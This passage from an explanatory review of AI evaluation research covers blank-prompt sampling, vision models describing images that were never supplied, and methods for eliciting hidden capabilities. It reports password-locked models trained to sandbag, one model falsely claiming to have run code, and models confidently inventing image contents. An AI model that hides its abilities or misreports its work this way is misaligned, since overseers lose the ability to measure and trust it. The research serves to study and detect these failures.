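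The prompts were nearly blank but not empty, and their style affected the results. Openings such as "This article presents" led to more text about medicine and biology, while "Let's think step by step." and lone punctuation marks led more often to mathematics and programming. The differences between families still persisted when Kwon and Zou split the prompts into two halves and compared them. Leaving out the template also affected the results, since models given the template often responded to the same prompts by asking what the user wanted to discuss.

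The topics that a model produces are a poor guide to what it does well. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2 per cent of samples, the lowest share of any family, yet Kwon and Zou say that it is not necessarily worse on law benchmarks. Their support for this is thin, since they cite a benchmark paper from 2023, before GPT-OSS existed. But there is a simple reason to expect a mismatch. The probability that a model spontaneously writes a legal question and then answers it correctly is

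P(question) × P(correct answer, given the question)

The number of correct answers a model produces on a subject depends on how often it writes about the subject and how often it is right, and only the second factor measures skill. Suppose one model writes legal questions in 0.2 per cent of samples and answers 90 per cent of them correctly, while another writes them in 5 per cent of samples and answers 30 per cent correctly. The second will produce correct legal answers about eight times as often (1.5 per cent of samples against 0.18 per cent), although it is much worse at law. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the study, accordingly says that this kind of sampling does not replace benchmarks.

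### What free generation can miss

Rare topics are also easy to miss altogether. If a topic appears in 0.2 per cent of samples, each sample has a 0.998 chance of not containing it. The chance that 500 independent samples all miss it is

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A researcher who read 500 samples would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a topic that the model does write about. Reading about 1,500 samples would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With 16,000, missing it is practically impossible, but a topic that appears once in a million samples would still go unseen about 98 per cent of the time.

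More samples do not always help. At each step, Kwon and Zou kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability, so a topic that could begin only with an excluded token would never appear, however many samples they drew. Many skills also have no topic of their own. For instance, a model may be good at correcting a user's grammar, but it can show this only if the text already contains something to correct.

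Free generation can still reveal much of what a model has stored. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. In one comparison, they gave it only the start-of-text marker, which is about as close to an empty prompt as possible. They scored how similar each output was in meaning to the nearest example from the first stage of the model's fine-tuning, and the average was 0.857. Adding the marker that opens a user's turn raised the average to 0.892.

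Using both markers, Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts. Some fine-tuning examples appeared almost unchanged in these texts, while others had no close match. The researchers filtered and processed the texts with Google's Gemini 2.5, then used about 930,000 of them to fine-tune a model that had not yet had this training. On most benchmarks it performed about as well as a model fine-tuned on the original data. The main exception was following instructions, where it scored 50 per cent and the other model scored 66. The researchers suspect that too few of the generated texts exercised that skill.

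What a model generates from a blank or nearly blank input is good evidence that the weights store something, but that may be a memorised answer rather than a general skill. One of the texts that Barbero and colleagues generated was an arithmetic question with a worked solution, nearly identical to an example in the training data. To find out whether the model could do the arithmetic, someone would have to give it the question with different numbers, as in Harding and Sharadin's test, and the input would then no longer be blank.

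## What can a vision model still do when the image is missing?

A vision-language model takes in an image and text and answers in text. Researchers often leave out the image as an experimental control. Any remaining accuracy must come from the text and the weights, and the difference from normal accuracy measures how much the image adds on that set of questions. People often infer more than this from the control, especially about whether a model can see.

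### Describing images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They counted a response that did neither as a mirage, meaning that the model had answered as though an image were there.

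Averaged over the categories, every model described missing images as if they were present more than 60 per cent of the time. Many evaluators routinely tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and adding such an instruction raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The descriptions could be very specific, as when Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate. When asked the same question about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

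A later check supports this way of counting, at least for absent images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar automatic judge with human annotators. The judge and the annotators agreed well when the model got a black image, but the judge overcounted mirages when the model got the wrong image.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than it reported normal findings. But the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when a user forgets to attach a file. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat applications than through the programming interfaces, until the researchers falsely mentioned an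 attachment in the chats too.

### How much accuracy remains

The next test used six standard benchmarks, three medical and three general. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on each with the images and then without them, leaving the prompts unchanged. They summarised the results with a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly without images and 80 per cent with them keeps 75 per cent of its normal accuracy (0.60/0.80). On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, and those for medical benchmarks were towards the top.

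The ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. If each question has four options, random guessing achieves 25 per cent, and subtracting this from both figures gives

(0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.35 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.64

Without the correction, a model that learned nothing from the text would still have a ratio of 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31, instead of zero. The correction also makes benchmarks easier to compare. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions, so guessing would score 50 per cent on average. If a model scored 65 per cent with images, guessing alone would give it an uncorrected ratio of 0.77.

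Asadi and colleagues do not correct for chance, but they report enough counts to make the correction for three models. The table covers MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with four options, and MedXpertQA-MM, which has expert medical questions with five options.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
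| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The corrected figures are well above zero, so the text does help these models. But they are much lower than the headline range, and for Gemini 3 Pro they are only about a third. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9 per cent without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

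Removing the image shows what a model can answer from the text alone, but not which source it relies on when it has both. A model might examine the image for every question, including those it could have answered from the text, and the 70 to 80 per cent figure would be the same. That figure therefore does not support the conclusion in The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* that the images contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 per cent of performance.

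Visual input sometimes lowers accuracy. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) tested four vision models on multiple-choice questions about videos of traffic accidents. On the MM-AU benchmark, the models averaged 53.3 per cent without the video and 48.6 per cent with it. Giving one of them more frames lowered its accuracy further. The text contained strong clues, since answers with one particular wording were correct 234 times. On another benchmark, SUTD-TrafficQA, average accuracy rose from 30.9 per cent without the video to 42.7 per cent with it. The ratio of these two scores is 0.72, similar to the figures in *Mirage*, but it falls to 0.33 after the 25 per cent expected by chance is subtracted from both.

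### Telling the model to guess

In these benchmark tests, Asadi and colleagues did not tell the models that the images were missing. They also tried a second prompt with GPT-5.1, in which they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess and a written reason. Accuracy was lower with this prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored lower with this prompt in 23, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

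Both conditions used the same weights and no image, so the difference in accuracy must come from the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 could answer more questions from text alone than it did when told to guess. Benchmark designers commonly tell a model to guess when they want to find questions that don't need the image, so they will miss some of those questions.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two prompts put the model into different modes. In their view, the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, while proceeding as if an image were present leads it to also use subtler patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers are written. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The longer prompt differed from the other in several ways, and the request for a written reason might have affected accuracy by itself.

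Another result does suggest that models have stored patterns from particular benchmarks. When Gemini 3 Pro had no images, telling it the benchmark's name raised its accuracy on both benchmarks tested. The name contains no information about what is on a particular microscope slide, but it may help the model use what it learned from similar questions during training, or from leaked copies of the test itself.

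### A text-only model and a chest X-ray benchmark

To test how well a model could score using such patterns alone, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a private test set, it scored higher than all the frontier vision models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

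The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. But the model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and the radiologists presumably had not. The result therefore mostly shows that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain enough regularities for a model to do very well without seeing the X-rays.

The text-only model has no visual skill, so its score must come from reading cues in the text. A vision model that succeeds without the image demonstrates the same ability to read cues, which is no evidence either way about whether it can read X-rays. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, its success at the visual task would be a coincidence.

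A model's score without images does not show how well it can use them. Two models could both score 60 per cent without images, yet with images one could stay at 60 while the other rises to 90. Even the model that stays at 60 may have good vision, if the questions are ones where the images add little. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models questions from ten sources, with and without the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, average accuracy was 41 per cent without images and 43 per cent with them. That small gain does not mean the models could hardly see, because their accuracy rose from 12 to 89 per cent on DocVQA, where the answers are in scanned documents.

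A test of visual skill has to give the model images and vary them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs of computer-generated scenes. The scenes in each pair differ in one fact that changes the answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that uses only the text will give the same answer twice and fail. Every model tested without images scored exactly zero, while a model with about 7 billion parameters got 77 per cent of the pairs right on the main task when it had the images.

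### Why training allows models to ignore images

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. The best possible model that ignores images does worse than the best model that uses them by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A is the answer, V is the image, Q is the question, and H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The difference, I, is the information the image adds once the question is known.

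When the image fully determines the answer to a yes/no question, a model that ignores it loses one bit of information per question if the text gives no clue, but only about 0.47 bits if the wording already makes "no" 90 per cent likely. The better the text predicts the answers in the training data, the less a model gains by learning to use the image.

Standard training data also contain no questions with a missing image, so training does not penalise a model for answering one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question. People mostly collect medical images that show something noteworthy, so such averaging could explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so much disease. However, they assumed the averaging in their mathematics and did not observe it inside a model.

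### Textual cues or false images?

A model could produce a mirage by working out a likely answer from the question and describing a picture to match, or by forming something like a false image internally and answering from that. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that both happen, and call them "textual biases" and "spurious images".

Researchers obtained answers from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with and without the image. If a model's two answers agreed and were worded similarly, they labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image as not mirage-like. They also paraphrased each question four times, looking for cases where the label changed even though the image and the question's meaning stayed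 the same.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to predict the label while the image was present. Trained on paraphrased pairs, simple probes on the main activations passed between layers were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time on individual benchmarks, where chance was 50 per cent. A classifier using only the words of the responses scored 45 to 67 per cent. So the activations carry some information about the label that this classifier missed, though the margin is sometimes small.

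The evidence for two kinds of mirage is less direct. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions say little about their answers. To measure how much a question helps, Ben-Levi and colleagues define a Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

Both probabilities are measured without giving the model the image. For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, meaning that reading the question made the model less confident in the correct answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from false images, while those on the other benchmarks have a mixture of causes, which would make them harder for one probe to detect.

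They present this as a hypothesis, and it needs more support. Nobody decoded a false image from the activations or showed that removing one would change the answer. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that examined the image and found what the question led it to expect would give the same answer with the image as without it. If false images occur, some of the model's visual processing would be active without an image, rather like the Boltzmann machine that produced digits while its visible layer was blank.

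### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for making benchmarks depend on vision. It tests every model in a comparison without the images and deletes each question that at least one model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, B-Clean deleted 74 to 77 per cent of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent after the deletions.

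Many of the deletions were probably due to luck. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

Guessing alone would therefore remove about 58 per cent of the questions from a four-option benchmark and about 49 per cent from a five-option one. The problem grows with the number of models compared. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, it flagged 61 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70 per cent expected from guessing alone. It flagged only 17.5 per cent of the open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, where guessing rarely works.

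The method also biases the remaining questions against the models. It keeps questions whose text led every model to a wrong answer, so GPT-5.1 could fall below the 20 per cent expected from guessing on a five-option test. The drop in accuracy after cleaning therefore does not measure how much of the original score came from text. Asadi and colleagues say that the results are only relative and do not apply to models outside the comparison. They note that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places both times, and on MMMU-Pro the new gap between them was 1.1 points on 428 questions, or about five questions.

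Korkut and colleagues also argue that B-Clean deletes questions for which the visual input is useful. This is likely in principle, since a lucky guess without that input can get any question deleted. Their main evidence is that video lowered a model's accuracy by 19.9 points on the cleaned version of MM-AU. But they also report that the model scored 23.5 per cent with video and 5.0 points below the 20 per cent chance level without it. Those figures imply that video raised its accuracy by about 8.6 points.

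A more lenient rule would reduce the effect of luck. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) deletes a question only if a group of models has an average score of at least two-thirds on it without images. This rule and a second filter, which deletes questions that every model answers correctly with the image, together removed 30 per cent of the items in 43 benchmarks.

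### Later models and models trained to decline

Models released after the *Mirage* study still answer when they lack the right image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. Each question came with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black image. The published mirage rates range from 57.3 to 75.0 per cent, but the maximum is 75 per cent because they include the condition with the right image, where a mirage can't occur. In the three conditions where the model should have declined, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty 76 per cent of the time, Kimi-K3 92 per cent and GPT-5.4 97 per cent. These figures may be somewhat high, because a response that accurately described the wrong image could also count.

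When told to classify the image before answering, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a black or wrong image as relevant only 15 per cent of the time, Kimi-K3 16 per cent and GPT-5.4 24 per cent. The two prompts were measured differently, one by a free answer and the other by a label, but the gap between the results is very large. These models can often tell that an image is unsuitable, but don't use this ability unless prompted to. The much weaker BLIP2 accepted every image under both prompts.

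Further training can make models decline to answer more often. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, training them to refuse in every case but the first. Over 15 training runs, mirage rates on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Fine-tuning one of the models only on questions with the right image instead raised its rate from 45 to 96 per cent.

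As a side effect, the models also refused some questions that came with the right image. In four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, between 3.5 and 25 per cent of valid images led to a refusal. In a separate test on one of the trained versions, adjusting the score of the token that begins a refusal, without retraining the model, reduced refusals on valid images from 29 to 10 per cent, while mirages rose from 6 to about 10 per cent. Since the weights had not changed, the model must already have been able to produce the answers that the refusals had replaced.

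## Does a capability remain when the prompt that brings it out is missing?

A language model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but need a different prompt. The wrong answers often look the same in both cases. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same benchmark questions under five prompting methods. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the small model Qwen3 4B scored 44.9 per cent with the standard prompt. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 66.2 per cent, and choosing a few worked examples for the prompt raised it to 68.6 per cent, so the standard score was well below what the model could achieve.

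Nobody knows what causes the remaining 31 per cent of wrong answers, though a better prompt might correct some of them. Changing the prompt made little difference to most models' scores on a test of finding errors in medical notes, and Aali and colleagues suspect that the models lack the knowledge. But the scores would be the same if nobody had yet found the right prompt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one test configuration, unless it includes an account of how the testers tried to bring the capabilities out.

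### Models with a known hidden skill

To test how well a method brings out hidden skills, researchers need models that they already know have those skills. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by fine-tuning a capable model on a set of problems with answers. The training answers were good when the prompt contained a certain phrase, the password, and came from a much weaker model when it didn't. The model learned to answer well with the password and badly without it.

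The phrase contains no information about coding or mathematics, so the good answers must depend on the weights. Without the phrase, the model does not write a good answer, whereas an output filter would hide one that the model had already written.

The main experiments used four tasks:

| Task | Problems | Capable model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
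| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

A fifth task, applying a chain of simple functions to a list of digits, was small enough for the researchers to train models from scratch.

In the four main tasks, the researchers used 10 per cent of the problems to train the weaker model so that it would at least attempt the task. They used another 40 per cent to tie the skill to the phrase, 30 per cent to try to restore the skill without the phrase, and 20 per cent for the final test. They compared the model's performance without the phrase after this attempt with its performance when given the phrase, which served as the upper limit.

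### How much fine-tuning restored

Fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a worked answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

The explanations of coding mistakes improved after a few examples but never reached the ceiling. The model had learned its best explanations through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, and these were better than anything it could learn by imitating the reference explanations. When the researchers used the strong model's own explanations as examples, performance came very close to the ceiling, so the earlier gap does not mean that part of the skill was lost.

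Fine-tuning on examples of one skill also restored skills tied to other phrases. In one version, each group of subjects had its own phrase, and fine-tuning on examples from one group usually restored the others about as well as fine-tuning on a mixture of all of them, although the results varied between subjects on the multiple-choice test. In another experiment, a single model had hidden skills in both coding and mathematics, and examples of one also helped to restore the other. A few hundred coding examples seem unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics, so this is good evidence that the skill was already stored.

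The cue could also be a problem's language and notation. One model solved mathematics problems well in English but imitated the weaker model when the problems were in Spanish and used a different notation. A few correct Spanish examples restored its performance on those problems.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their full ability, even with many examples. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with no examples, only a signal for whether each answer was correct. This recovered most of the performance in coding and in explaining mistakes if the weaker model being imitated was good enough. It worked less well in mathematics because Pythia-1B almost never solves such problems, so a model imitating it produced few correct answers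 to reward. Training that only rewards correct answers can therefore fail to bring out a skill the model fully has, if the model almost never shows it unprompted.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations while it runs. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on a new kind of model built to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. They recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

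More recent work has partly overturned the result on steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models on school science questions. They compared each model's activations with and without the password, and then set one component of the activations to the value it has when the password is present. They measured success as

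recovery = (accuracy after the change − hidden accuracy) ÷ (full accuracy − hidden accuracy)

Recovery was between 94 and 101 per cent, about the same as for fine-tuning. Changing a random component recovered nothing. In one model examined closely, accuracy stayed low as the component moved towards its unlocked value, then rose steeply a little past halfway. The AND unit has the same kind of threshold. Earlier steering methods could fail because they pushed the activations in the right direction but not past the threshold.

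The method did not work on the more resistant kind of model, and it was unreliable for coding in a general-purpose model. It also needs a record of the model performing well, and an evaluator who has one already knows the model has the skill.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, removed this requirement. They used 40 questions with correct answers to work out a change to the activations. With this change, known as steering, average accuracy on new questions rose from 5 to 85 per cent across six models with hidden science knowledge. Fine-tuning reached 88 per cent, and the models scored 92 per cent when nothing was hidden. By the formula above, steering recovered about 92 per cent of the gap and fine-tuning about 95 per cent.

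The starting score was 5 per cent on questions with four options, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model can score that far below chance only by using information about which answer is correct.

### Are deliberately hidden skills a fair model of ordinary ones?

All of these models were trained to hide a skill. That training may have left the skill intact and only added a simple switch, which would be easy to remove. A skill that nobody has ever prompted well might be stored differently, perhaps in pieces that no single change brings together. If so, results from deliberately hidden skills would make elicitation look easier than it usually is.

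Greenblatt and colleagues took this objection seriously because earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes. They trained small transformers, with 18 million parameters, to apply functions in sequence. In a typical problem, the model received four digits and the names of two of 32 functions. It had to write the result of the first function, then apply the second function to that result and write the answer. Without the password, 16 of the 32 functions returned their input unchanged.

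Some of these models learned all the functions first and then learned to hide half of them. Others were trained on both kinds of answer from the start, so the skill was never freely available. The second group needed two to four times as much data to restore the skill to the same extent, but still only a small number of examples.

This answers the objection only partly. It shows that the results do not depend entirely on hiding a skill after it has formed, but the models trained from scratch still practised the full skill whenever the password was present, and the task was tiny. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that ordinary hidden capabilities may depend on context in more complicated ways, and that models may be less inclined to produce the good answers in those cases. Better evidence has to come from cues that researchers did not deliberately train into the model.

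### A cue that arose in ordinary training

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a latent capability in Olmo-3-7B, an open language model. They tested the base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or solve problems. It solved 42 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions, and 78 per cent when the researchers began each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning solved 75 per cent.

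The opening contains no mathematics and no instruction to reason, so it is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. It made the answers longer, but other openings produced even longer answers and lower scores than no opening. The model also scored higher with this opening than without it when both sets of answers had the same length limit.

To see what reinforcement learning had added, the researchers split the probability of a response into two parts:

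P(opening and answer | problem) = P(opening | problem) × P(answer | problem, opening)

The base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning differed most in their first two tokens. After that, they made similar predictions when given the same text. This suggests that the training largely made the model more likely to start in a way that already led to good reasoning.

The researchers then traced the cue's effect to Olmo's training data. In one stage of training, "Okay" opened 83 per cent of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning. They repeated a shortened version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. Starting answers with "Chicken" gave 2.4 per cent accuracy after training on the original data and 37.2 per cent after training on the edited data. Starting with "Okay" still gave 38.3 per cent accuracy in the edited model, because "Okay" had already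 begun to help before this stage. But the model's probability of writing "Okay" after the full stop and blank line had fallen from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, so it would produce the cue itself only about once in two million attempts.

A skill can also depend on the sampling procedure, another of the background conditions that Harding and Sharadin list. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model gives a high overall probability. With this method and no extra training, the base model reasoned as well as a version trained by reinforcement learning.

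Researchers do not always find this much hidden capability in ordinary models. Wang and colleagues tried the same search on Llama-3.1-8B and found no opening that helped. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, trained a small add-on that selects which parts of a model's activations to amplify for each question. It raised MMLU-Pro scores by 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points across seven ordinary models, far less than the 80 points that steering restored in the models with hidden science knowledge. The ordinary models may have had little hidden skill at these questions, or the method may have missed it.

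In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell such cases apart, although they studied habits rather than skills. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B occasionally claims to have run code that it has not run, but only a large search finds prompts that make it do so. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of this behaviour and let only 5 per cent of the trainable parameters change, it reached 64 per cent of the score it got when all of them could change. The figure was zero for lashing out angrily, which the same search had never found in this model. The difference disappeared when the researchers let too many or too few parameters change, and they have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

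### Image generators that could draw before they could be asked

A skill can also be present before ordinary prompts can bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the generators had never seen. To succeed, a generator has to treat colour and size as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

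The researchers saved copies of each generator during training and tested them in three ways:

- They gave an ordinary prompt, with numbers specifying the size and colour.
- They gave an exaggerated prompt, which asked for a stronger blue than the training pictures contained.
- They gave an ordinary prompt but strengthened the component for "blue" in the network's internal representation of it.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

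The methods that ask more forcefully for blue cannot have supplied the skill themselves, because they failed before about 6,000 steps. The skill appeared abruptly, at nearly the same point in every run. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that reads the prompt and put it into earlier copies. Where the finished network responded to ordinary prompts, this made earlier copies respond too, starting with those from about when the other methods began to work. The later training therefore seems to have mainly taught the network to connect prompts to an ability it already had.

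The exaggerated prompt is still a prompt, so the generators had the skill at 6,000 steps by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. A test on celebrity photographs is harder to classify. A generator trained without pictures of women wearing hats did not learn to draw them from ordinary prompts within 2 million steps, but changing its internal representations produced such pictures from about 500,000 steps. If no prompt could do the same, the generator would lack the skill by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, while Park and colleagues would say it had the skill but could not perform it.

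Most of this evidence comes from very simple pictures, and Park and colleagues present the general claim about generative models as a hypothesis. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) offers a partial parallel in language models. It tested saved copies of several public models for the ability to continue a repeated random sequence. An internal component that this ability depends on formed before the models could do the task. In OLMo-2, the component was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when the ability was still absent. This finding is weaker than Park and colleagues' because the component is only one part of the skill, and nobody showed that the model could do the task at that point with a different prompt.

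### Why failure shows less than success

Success at a task proves that a model has the skill, but failure does not prove that it lacks the skill, and better prompting cannot entirely remove this asymmetry. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal argument for this based on which inputs a system can tell apart.

A model that cannot distinguish "23 + 34" from "24 + 34" must give both questions the same answer, so it will get at least one of them wrong. Answering both correctly therefore proves that a model can tell them apart. But a model that can tell them apart could still give the same answer to both, just as the less able model does, so a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model lacks an ability only if the evaluator assumes that the model is not holding back what it can do.

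The argument covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. A program that copies its input can distinguish every sum from every other but cannot add. The argument also uses a broader definition of what a model has than Greenblatt and colleagues do. If a model behaved like a weaker one on every possible input, no prompt would bring out the skill, so by their definition the model would not have it. This makes little practical difference for a language model, since nobody can test every input.

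Failed prompts can still be good evidence that a capability is missing. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that six approaches to prompting each got only two or three of 30 very hard exam questions right. It recommends changing the model in such cases instead of searching for better prompts. That is reasonable advice, but the strength of the evidence for missing knowledge depends on how often these approaches would have succeeded if the model had the knowledge.

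Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has a skill, and tries a method that finds such skills with probability d when they are present and never reports one that is absent. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the skill is there anyway is

(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

Let d be the probability that a prompt brings out a capability if the model has it. If d is 0.9, one failure reduces the chance that the model has the capability from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If d is 0.3, the chance is still about 41 per cent. More prompts of the same kind may not help much, since they may all fail for the same reason.

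Researchers can estimate d by testing models with known hidden skills. If fine-tuning restores nearly all of the performance in many such models, its failure on a new model becomes more informative. But the estimate applies only to skills hidden in a similar way. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are weaker evidence about ordinary failures than about deliberate concealment, because a model may need many more examples when good answers are less prominent in what it has learned. For a skill that nobody hid, d could be much lower.

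## Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach it?

A model that translates French well after fine-tuning may not have been able to before, because the fine-tuning may have been a reverse fink, a test that produces the ability it is meant to detect. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem with their password-locked models because they knew in advance that the models had the skill. With an ordinary model, evaluators have to work out whether fine-tuning elicited a skill already in the weights or taught a new one.

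Accuracy before and after fine-tuning is not enough to tell whether the training revealed a capability or taught it. Suppose two models each score 25 per cent on a four-choice test, the same as guessing, and 90 per cent after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 questions. One may have already had the relevant knowledge but answered in the wrong form, while the other learned the subject from the 1,000 questions. The second model had to learn more from the training data. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data, in bits.

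### Loss as a number of bits

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on a question is

loss = −log₂ p(correct answer)

A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. If the probability is 0.87, the loss is about 0.2 bits. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p, so the loss is also the number of bits needed to send the correct answer to someone who already has the question and the same model.

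Donoway and colleagues apply this idea to a whole training run. They imagine that Alice has a set of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it.

1. Alice uses her model's probabilities to encode the first answer, and sends it.
2. Bob decodes the answer with his copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that question and answer, which keeps the copies identical.
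4. They do the same for each remaining question.

As the models improve, Alice needs fewer bits per answer. By the end, Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The total number of bits she sent is the sum of the losses on each example, measured before the model trained on it.

Some of those bits did not help the model with anything else. If the final model still has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new questions, then about 0.2 bits of each answer remain unpredictable to it. Subtracting this amount for every example gives the excess description length, or EDL:

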